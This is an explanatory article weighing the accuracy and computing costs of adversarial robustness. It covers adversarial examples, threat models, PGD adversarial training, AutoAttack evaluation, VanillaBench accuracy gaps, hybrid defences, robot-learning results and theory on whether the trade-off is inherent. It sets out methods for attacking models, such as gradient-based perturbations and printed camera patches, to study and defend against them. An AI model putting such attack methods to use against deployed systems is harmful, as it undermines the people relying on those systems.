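# Is worst-case robustness worth its cost in accuracy and computing?

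## What is worst-case robustness, and what is the case against paying for it?

Worst-case robustness, or adversarial robustness, is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "dog" or "lorry" to a picture, though the same problem affects spam filters, malware detectors and language models. Researchers can train models to resist such alterations better, but these models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs and take several times as much computing to train. Some researchers and practitioners conclude that most organisations should not train models this way, because attacks on their systems are rare.

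An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's colour values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and gave both versions to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. A person sees no difference between them. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to a caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures.

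Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such small changes to simple addition. A model multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the results. If a picture has n colour values, the weights have an average size of m, and an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε × m × n. For a photograph, n can exceed 100,000. Random noise of the same size does little because its shifts mostly cancel out, so a model can cope well with random noise and still fail against noise chosen by an attacker. In their experiments on handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples, one trained on random noise misclassified 86.2%, and one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

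### What an attacker may do

No model can withstand an attacker who is free to repaint the whole image or rewrite the model's weights. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats this statement as part of the defence, because without it no experiment could prove the defence wrong.

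Some attackers want any wrong label, while others want a particular one. The maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless.

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits what the attacker may change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, sets it at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A budget of 8/255 means that each colour value may move by up to 8 steps out of 255. This is an ℓ∞ budget, which limits the largest single change, whereas an ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes. In both cases, researchers choose a limit small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

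Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Someone writing malware can change the file as much as they like, provided it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that limiting attacks to small changes matches real threats poorly, but they defend it as a minimum test, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Passing the test doesn't show that a model will withstand such an attacker. A deployer who trains a model to be robust at 8/255 gets protection against changes of that kind, which may not be the kind its attackers use.

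The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this inside knowledge and can typically only send inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Evaluators usually assume the white-box case, following an old rule of cryptography that a defence should hold even when its design is public. They also want adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Some defences scramble the signals that standard attacks follow, so those attacks fail and the defence looks strong, but an attacker who knows about the scrambling can recover the signals another way. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very little use.

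### How adversarial training works

The usual way to build a robust model is adversarial training, which means training it on attacked versions of its own training inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues already used a simple form of it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work builds on:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

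Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label and D is the population the examples come from. S is the set of changes δ the budget allows. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on x, while adversarial training minimises the average of the largest loss an attacker can cause by making an allowed change to x.

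The formula contains two tasks, one inside the other. The inner task attacks the model by holding its weights fixed and looking for the change to a given picture, within the budget, that increases its loss most. The outer task then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures. Training alternates between the two tasks. After each adjustment, the old attacks no longer fit the new weights, so the computer must construct new ones for the next batch of pictures, which takes most of the extra computing.

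Nobody can solve the inner task exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small move:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient, ∇L, shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the model's error. PGD moves every value by a step α in the direction that increases the error. If a value is then outside the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the edge. For CIFAR-10, the team trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, starting from a random point inside the budget. Seven steps of 2 could move a value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep it within the budget.

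To test whether PGD comes close to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is decent evidence that attacks of this type rarely find anything much worse, though the team grants that isolated worse points could exist. The one-step attack takes less computing but was a poor substitute. At the full perturbation budget for CIFAR-10, networks trained against it learned to handle only that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

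In their CIFAR-10 tests, a wide network labelled 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network still got 45.8% right against a 20-step white-box PGD attack. It did better against attackers who could not see inside it, scoring 64.2% against a seven-step attack built on a separately trained copy and 86.0% against one built on a copy with ordinary training. White-box figures thus measure accuracy against a stronger attacker than many deployed systems will face.

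### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker can alter each input within the budget.

Clean accuracy is easy to measure, but robust accuracy strictly requires the model to be right under every permitted change, and checking them all is computationally infeasible for all but small networks. Croce and colleagues therefore report the accuracy that remains under strong attacks. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might make the model misclassify more pictures. Mathematical proofs can provide a lower bound, but it is often very pessimistic.

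Measured robustness depends heavily on the quality of the attack, and PGD alone can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to the usual loss function. When a model is almost certain of the right label, the gradient of that loss shrinks to practically zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all of the model's internal scores by a constant doesn't change its answers, but in one of their tests it made the attack work again.

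Their remedy, AutoAttack, is now the common test for image classifiers. It runs four attacks in order and passes on to each only the pictures that have survived so far:

- a version of PGD that shortens its own steps when progress stalls;
- the same method with a loss function that rescaling cannot disable;
- a search for the smallest change that alters the label;
- a black-box attack that uses the model's outputs and no gradients.

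Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Croce and colleagues likewise invite adaptive attacks on the models in their leaderboard, and they exclude some types of defence, such as models that answer at random, because a standard test cannot evaluate them reliably. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the protection a buyer can expect within the stated threat model.

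### The argument against deployment

The case for leaving robust models on the shelf, of which Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the fullest statement, runs as follows:

1. A robust model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs than a standard model, meaning one with the usual training and no defence against attacks.
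2. A robust model costs more to train.
3. Attacks are a very small share of the inputs that most deployed systems receive.
4. A mistake under attack is not so much more harmful than an ordinary mistake that it makes up the difference.
5. So most deployers should use a standard model.

Most specialists would agree that worst-case robustness lowers accuracy and makes training require more computing. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) acknowledged both drawbacks in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, which shares an author with the PGD work, but noted that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training data are scarce. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with the best standard models for the same data and found that every robust one had lower clean accuracy. Bunzel likens the gap to an insurance premium and suggests that two percentage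 points might be acceptable, while ten might make a model unusable. In a 2025 presentation for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev told organisations that they cannot maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness and must set priorities for each use.

The premises about how often attacks happen and how much harm they do depend on where a model is used, so leaderboards can't settle them. On every 1,000 ordinary pictures, the robust CIFAR-10 network makes 79 more mistakes than the standard one. On every 1,000 pictures under white-box attack, it gets 458 right, while a standard network would get nearly all of them wrong. Which difference matters more depends on how many incoming pictures are attacks and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

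The argument is therefore conditional. Carlini and colleagues write that if an attack is very improbable and errors under attack do little harm, "it may be unacceptable to incur any decrease in clean accuracy". Goodfellow, Mądry and Tsipras are among the co-authors, so this concession comes partly from people who helped to invent adversarial training. In the same guide, they question a favourite example of the field, the doctored road sign that fools a self-driving car, because attackers may have little financial reason to make one. But both conditions must hold. A company that faces constant and expensive fraud can be right to choose the robust model even though it is less accurate and costs more to train.

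People can accept this argument and still study worst-case attacks. Carlini and colleagues list three reasons to do so, two of which apply even without an attacker. One is safety testing. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching the fault, while a deliberate search for failures may find it. The other is scientific. Imperceptible changes can reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to the level of guessing, which suggests that it decides in a very different way from people. Raff and colleagues agree that the research would be worth doing even if no real attack ever took place. Testing also avoids the main drawback at issue here, the loss of clean accuracy, because a deployer can attack a standard model, learn where it breaks, and then deploy it unchanged.

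Critics of the argument make three replies. Some say that a rare attack can do more damage than many ordinary mistakes combined. Others say that attackers adapt and multiply, so a low rate of attack today is a poor guide to the rate after a model is deployed. Still others say that robust models learn better internal representations of their inputs, which would make them worth having even if nobody attacked.

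## How much ordinary accuracy does a robust model lose?

The first argument against deploying robust models is that they make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Papers on new defences seldom show how many more, because they tend to report a robust model's clean and robust accuracy but not a standard model's accuracy on the same pictures. In July 2026, Bunzel's VanillaBench made this comparison for every robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard, the newest of which was from 2024. Bunzel subtracted the accuracy of each of several standard models from each robust model's clean accuracy.

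The pictures come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Those in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 measure 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. CIFAR-10 is tested with both an ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ2 budget, which makes four test settings in all. The table gives the average for each setting, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Test setting | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Gap to the best standard model | Gap to a standard model of the same architecture |
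|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-100. ImageNet has ten times as many classes and a smaller loss, but its budget is half as large, so the two rows don't show how the loss depends on the number of classes.

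### Which standard model to compare with

On ImageNet, comparing a robust model with a standard model of the same architecture (arrangement of layers and connections), instead of with the best standard model, more than halves the accuracy gap. The best standard model in VanillaBench classifies 91.0% of ImageNet images correctly. Robustness researchers mostly use less accurate architectures, which typically reach about 83% with ordinary training. Part of the 17.9-point gap therefore comes from the choice of architecture rather than from adversarial training.

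To learn what adversarial training does to a network, a scientist should compare robust and standard models with the same architecture. Someone deploying a model has no reason to hold the architecture fixed, because they are choosing between the best robust model and the best standard model they can get. If the standard model is more accurate because of its newer design, choosing the robust one still means giving up that accuracy.

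The best standard model people can get may be less accurate than those at the top of the leaderboard, some of which depend on enormous outside collections of training pictures. Robust models score an average of 9.5 points below the median standard model on ImageNet, which scores 82.6%.

The averages also include robust models that nobody would deploy today. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 goes back to 2018 and includes a small network with provable guarantees that gets only 44.7% of unaltered pictures right. Four other entries gave up clean accuracy and still have a robust accuracy below 2%. For someone who can choose freely among published models, the most useful figures are probably those for the ten most robust models in each ℓ∞ setting. Bunzel found that their clean accuracy was on average 5.9 points below that of the best standard model on CIFAR-10, 21.2 points below on CIFAR-100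 and 13.1 points below on ImageNet.

The figures for matched architectures are uncertain because many of the matches are proxies. Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 models, but used proxies for 94 of them because nobody had published a standard accuracy for the exact network. For example, the smaller WideResNet-40-8 stands in for WideResNet-70-16, a very large network common in this research. With exact matches only, the gap is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, so that gap stays at 8.5. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain, since only ten of its 38 matches are exact.

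Even a comparison of exactly matched models may understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The highest-ranked robust models for CIFAR-10 learned from 50 million to 300 million extra synthetic images, while the matched standard networks generally learned from the original training set. For ImageNet, Bunzel used standard models with their original training recipe, although improved recipes exist. More data or a better recipe would probably raise the standard models' accuracy and widen the gap.

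Out of a million ordinary ImageNet photographs, the average robust model mislabels about 269,000 and its matched standard model about 184,000, a gap of about 8.5 percentage points. The same gap can matter more on an easier task. On CIFAR-10, the top-ranked robust model trails the best standard model by less than six points but makes more than twelve times as many mistakes, about 63,000 per million pictures compared with 5,000. On ImageNet, the most robust model trails the best standard one by twelve points but makes only 2.4 times as many mistakes.

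### The smallest losses

In all three ℓ∞ settings, a hybrid that runs a standard and a robust model side by side has the smallest gap. The leaderboard's figures show that adaptive smoothing has the smallest gap on CIFAR-10, 4.27 points, though Bunzel credits that record to MixedNUTS, a later hybrid whose gap is 4.31. Adaptive smoothing also has the smallest gap on CIFAR-100, 10.9 points, compared with about 21 for the best non-hybrid model, according to RobustBench. On ImageNet, MixedNUTS has the smallest gap, 9.5 points behind the best standard model and about one point behind the median.

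Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, start from an observation about confidence. Robust models are usually much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, and this remains true under attack. Standard models under attack are often wrong with almost complete confidence. The hybrid should therefore follow the robust model when that model is confident and the standard model otherwise. It does this by averaging their outputs:

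$$f(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x)$$

Here g(x) gives probability 1 to the standard model's chosen label and 0 to every other label, h(x) gives the robust model's probabilities after an adjustment, and α is a weight between ½ and 1. When the two models disagree, the hybrid uses the robust model's label only if its probability in h(x) exceeds that of the standard model's label by more than (1−α)/α. In the CIFAR-100 version α is 0.986, so a lead of about 0.014 is enough. This low threshold works because the adjustment has already increased the large leads and shrunk the small ones almost to zero.

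The method needs no further training. It attacks 1,000 pictures to measure the robust model's confidence, then searches a few hundred settings of the adjustment in under ten seconds on a laptop. The table lists clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

| Data | Standard model alone | Robust model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% / 0% | 93.3% / 71.1% | 95.2% / 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.4% / 0% | 75.2% / 42.7% | 83.1% / 41.8% |
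| ImageNet | 86.2% / 0% | 78.9% / 59.6% | 81.5% / 58.5% |

On CIFAR-100, the hybrid recovers nearly eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. The trade-off is less favourable on CIFAR-10, where it recovers 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.4 points of robust accuracy. In all three cases, the hybrid's clean accuracy remains between three and eight points below that of its standard component.

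The robustness figures deserve some trust because Bai and colleagues designed attacks for this defence. Reducing the standard model's output to a single label blocks the gradient an attacker would follow, so they gave the attack a smooth substitute. Without part of this adaptation, the CIFAR-100 hybrid would have appeared about one point more robust than it is.

The hybrid needs more computing to label a picture than its standard half alone, since both networks must run. It needs about five times as much on CIFAR-10 and twice as much on ImageNet. Training the robust half beforehand takes additional computing.

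A robust model also loses less accuracy when the attacker is limited to smaller changes. In VanillaBench's ℓ2 setting, the changes may have a combined size of at most 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Moving all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 would give a combined size of about 1.7. The ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels, but the total change allowed is much smaller, and the average loss within one architecture drops from 7.6 points to 3.5.

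The most robust model in this setting classifies 95.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, slightly more than its matched standard network, though that network is a smaller stand-in. Only one ImageNet model is also more accurate than its match, by 0.39 percentage points. A model trained for the smaller perturbation budget loses less accuracy, but it protects against a weaker attacker.

### Which classes lose most

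An average loss of eight points could mean eight points in every class or far more in a few. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD attacks and counted the errors in each class. All ten classes have the same number of pictures. The table shows the two hardest and two easiest classes for the standard model.

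| Class | Errors on clean pictures, standard model | Errors on clean pictures, robust model | Errors under attack, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

Adversarial training roughly tripled the error rate for both cats and cars. Cats had a much higher error rate to begin with, so accuracy fell 23.5 points on cats but only 4.3 on cars. Cats and dogs make up a fifth of the pictures but account for close to half of the added mistakes.

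The errors under attack count against the idea that this is a uniform worsening that hurts most where the task is hardest. The standard model failed on every attacked picture in all four classes. Adversarial training lowered the error rate by 66 points for cars but by only 17 for cats, the class that gained the least protection and also lost the most ordinary accuracy.

Xu and colleagues reproduce the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Two classes form clouds of points, one more spread out than the other, and a straight boundary separates them. A classifier that must withstand shifts of size ε behaves as if the centres of the clouds were closer together. Its best boundary lies nearer to the spread-out cloud, so it makes fewer mistakes on the compact class and more on the spread-out one. In this model, the robust objective itself causes the imbalance, which is more than a by-product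 of lower average accuracy.

Even the standard model's error rate was six times higher for cats than for cars. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) similarly found that differences between classes exist after normal training and that adversarial training tends to widen them.

Researchers have since tried to even out robustness across classes, for example by giving weak classes more weight or adjusting the training for each class separately, as *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes. These methods help but haven't removed the problem. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), cats and deer were still the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 classes, and a method that improved their robustness made some stronger classes slightly less robust.

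A model's average accuracy can therefore look acceptable to a deployer even when its loss on one class is unacceptable. If a car's camera system loses two points of accuracy overall but most of the loss falls on pedestrians, the average is a poor guide to its safety. Anyone with labelled test pictures can easily check this by counting the errors for each class before choosing a model.

### Robots

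A robot's mistakes can add up, unlike a classifier's, because one wrong turn changes the robot's next camera image. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, therefore tested a physical four-wheeled carrier robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One network detects hand gestures that switch the following on and off, and a second turns laser rangefinder readings into movements.

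The team trained the gesture network with budgets of 0, 1 and 2 steps out of 255 and tested each version in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask. The standard network (budget 0) and the one with a budget of 1 each wrongly switched the robot on or off twice. The network with a budget of 2 did so 18 times, even though people cannot see changes of that size.

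For the second network, the team used a stricter method related to adversarial training, which guarantees that the robot never drives forward when the rangefinder detects an obstacle within 20 centimetres. With the standard network, the robot completed all seven scenarios. Under three increasingly strict versions of the guarantee, it completed five, four and none. Seven scenarios are a small test, but the robot completed fewer each time the guarantee became stricter. However, an attacker who altered the readings could make the standard network drive the robot forward with a large object ten centimetres away.

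In the later, much larger re-examination, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models to see whether newer techniques had solved the problem. They tried larger networks, vision transformers (which process a picture as a sequence of patches), smoother internal functions, different training settings and a method that also perturbs the network's weights during training.

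In the driving task, networks trained on camera images from summer and winter steered a simulated car. Each model drove 200 test runs in those seasons and 200 more in autumn and at night. Most standard models completed all the summer and winter runs without leaving the road, but no model adversarially trained with large perturbations drove safely. Adversarial training also made every design drive worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn, so in this test robustness to small worst-case changes did not extend to a change of season.

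In the gesture task, accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew. A ResNet50 network scored 93.5% on new pictures with standard training, and 86.1%, 76.0%, 68.6% and 51.8% with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8. It had only about 2,000 pictures to learn from, and these losses are far larger than those on the big image collections. In the laser navigation task, safety training lowered accuracy by around ten points at the milder levels, and no network trained this way reached the 80% that the team considers necessary for acceptable behaviour on the real robot.

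Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude, but this can't be a simple comparison of percentage points. With a budget of 4, ResNet50 lost 25 points of accuracy on new pictures, while its robust accuracy on the validation set rose by 75 points against an attack simpler than AutoAttack. Elsewhere they make a narrower claim, that newer techniques bring single-digit improvements and adversarial training does about ten times as much harm. This fits their data better than the broad claim, which also requires the assumption that a robot will seldom meet an attacker.

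One of their results also goes against the trend. A large vision transformer, trained with the full budget of 8 and with perturbed weights, reached 88.9% on new pictures and 89.7% under attack. With standard training, the same network scored 85.9% and 20.8%. Robust training therefore caused no loss of ordinary accuracy within that architecture, but the robust model was about five points less accurate than the best standard model of any design, which scored 94.1%.

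Newer robots use much larger models, and recent tests of these have found smaller losses. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action policies, which control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The attacker places a conspicuous printed patch in the camera's view rather than faintly changing every pixel. The defence further trains only the part of the model that processes images, using attacked images.

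Across three policies and two sets of simulated tasks, this training lowered success without an attack by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. With about 500 trials per figure, chance alone could produce any one of these drops, though success fell in all six comparisons. The gains under attack were far larger. For one policy on longer tasks, the training raised success with patches on both cameras from 10.0% to 85.2%. When the team designed new patches against the defended model, its success fell to 43.8%, still well above the undefended model's 10.0%.

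The protection was also narrow. For another policy, the same defence raised success from zero to 60.4% against the patches used in training, but only to 2.8% against a different type of patch attack. With a second training method, success was above 70% against both types, and ordinary success fell by 0.2 points. These results come from one team and one family of simulated tasks. They don't show whether the smaller loss is due to the larger models, the different kind of attack or the restriction to one part of the network.

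Zhang and colleagues also ran trials on a physical tabletop arm, with 100 attempts at each of four tasks under each condition. The undefended arm succeeded in 68.0% of attempts without a patch and 20.3% with one. Adversarial training raised success with the patch to 48.5%. They don't report results for the defended arm without a patch, so the physical trials don't measure any loss in ordinary performance.

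Deployers whose robots face bumps and slips, but no attackers, may be able to improve performance both with and without disturbances. In *RePO-VLA* (2026), a person disturbed two robot arms during their tasks by moving objects, getting in the way or making the grip slip. A policy trained on examples of recovery, with four times the initial amount of such data, had a higher success rate on two tasks than an existing policy, by 45 percentage points in undisturbed trials and 55 in disturbed ones. These figures are rough because there were only ten trials per task, and nobody searched for the worst possible disturbance.

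## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Accuracy and robustness may conflict in the data themselves, in which case any robust model will make extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. But the loss may instead come from current training methods, and a better method could remove it. Researchers have proved theorems that favour each view, but the proofs rest on assumptions about the data that nobody can fully check for real photographs.

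### A dataset where the conflict is certain

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a dataset for which they could prove that accuracy and robustness conflict. Each example belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 with equal probability and has d + 1 features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } q\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-q\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

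The strong feature, x₁, equals the label with probability q, for example 95%. The other features are weak. Each one is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted towards the label by a small amount η.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each weak feature alone predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But the noise mostly cancels in their average, which has a standard deviation of 0.01. The average's expected value is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A standard model will rely on the weak features because together they are more accurate than the strong one.

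An attacker with a perturbation budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature against the label. For class +1, the average of these features moves from 0.03 to −0.03, so a model that relies on that average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature has a size of 1, so a shift of 0.06 barely affects it.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this dataset. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

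$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,\delta$$

With q = 0.95, the fraction equals 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%. Tsipras and colleagues give the same two figures.

The limit follows from counting examples. Out of 1,000 examples, the strong feature matches the label in 950 and points to the wrong class in 50. When an attacker reverses the weak features of one of the 950, the result looks exactly like an unaltered example from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so it gets the attacked example right only as often as it gets the unaltered one wrong. With 99% clean accuracy, it makes 10 mistakes on the unaltered examples. If all 10 fall among the 50 whose strong feature is wrong, it misclassifies a fifth of them, and so it correctly classifies a fifth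 of the 950 after the attack, which is 190 of the 1,000, or 19%. If the mistakes fall elsewhere, robust accuracy is even lower.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right with or without an attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points in this dataset. More data would not help, because even a classifier built with perfect knowledge of how the data arise would be fragile if it minimized ordinary mistakes.

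The theorem doesn't show that photographs resemble this dataset. People seem to be a counterexample to the trade-off, since they recognise pictures accurately and small perturbations don't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because those models use brittle features that people ignore.

### Fragile features in real pictures

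Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in real image collections. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from a picture, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if it still does after the attacker's worst permitted change:

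$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

A feature that meets only the first condition is predictive but fragile. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any predictive feature, but adversarial training penalises it for using fragile ones, so the model loses the information they carry.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether networks learn from fragile features. The experiment took CIFAR-10 training pictures and chose a random target class for each. Each picture was altered imperceptibly until a standard model assigned it to the target class, and its label was changed to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs called "ship" and cats called "lorry". A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of normal test pictures correctly, compared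 with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original pictures. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the same procedure gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for training on the originals.

The alterations might also have slightly strengthened visible features of the target class, and a separate analysis by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. A second version of the experiment guards against it by tying the target to the true class, so that, for instance, every dog gets the label "cat". A network that learned from the visible features would label the dogs in the test set as cats. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 43.7%, so the network must have learned mainly from the imperceptible changes, and what it learned also applied to unaltered pictures.

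The team also tried to remove the fragile features from the training pictures. For each one, they took an unrelated picture and changed it until a robust model's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. Ordinary training on the changed pictures produced a network with considerable robustness. When they used a standard model to make the pictures instead, the network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

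These experiments are good evidence that real pictures contain something like the weak features of the constructed dataset, but they don't show that an accurate model needs those features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar setting in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and robust.

Later work also disputes how much of a model's weakness fragile features explain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that such bugs might exist. Repairing a blind spot need not remove any useful information, so this part of the weakness might be fixable without reducing accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023)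 questions whether fragile features are useful, arguing that if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

If pictures of a cat and a dog were so similar that an attacker could turn both into the same image, no classifier could get both right under attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in four common image collections. For each picture, they found the most similar picture with a different label and recorded the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If this distance is more than twice the attacker's budget, the attacker can't turn both pictures into the same image.

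| Data | Usual budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

On CIFAR-10, turning any training picture into one from another class would require changing at least one colour value by about 54 steps out of 255. The usual attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps. The 54-step figure excludes a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures.

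Yang and colleagues then prove that if all possible members of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes of up to r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. After a change of up to r, it is at most r from the cat class and at least r from every other class, so "cat" remains the best answer.

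This proof doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because that theorem concerns a dataset whose classes overlap. Yang and colleagues argue that classes of pictures don't overlap, and conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification.

But they measured samples, while the proof assumes that all possible cats and dogs are far apart. They acknowledge this limit, which is serious because samples from the constructed dataset would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two examples from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker needs a budget of only 0.06. Yet no classifier for that dataset can be both 99% accurate and robust. Finding no close pairs in a sample rules out one simple cause of conflict, but it can't establish that an accurate and robust classifier exists for new pictures.

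Even if a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, a computer may be unable to learn it from examples. The nearest-member classifier, for instance, needs to know every possible cat in advance. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) contains a "No Free Robustness" theorem about a family of two-class problems. For each problem, a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists, and a simple learning method finds one with 100% clean accuracy. Yet any learning method's average robust accuracy over the family is below 51%, hardly better than guessing. In every problem, one fragile feature determines the label. The robust features also determine it, but by a rule that varies from problem to problem and can't be inferred from a limited sample.

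Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that learning is the obstacle. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network got about 93% of attacked training pictures right but only 43.5% of attacked test pictures. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% in training and 83.5% in testing. The network was therefore flexible enough to fit the training pictures robustly, but what it learned carried over poorly to new ones.

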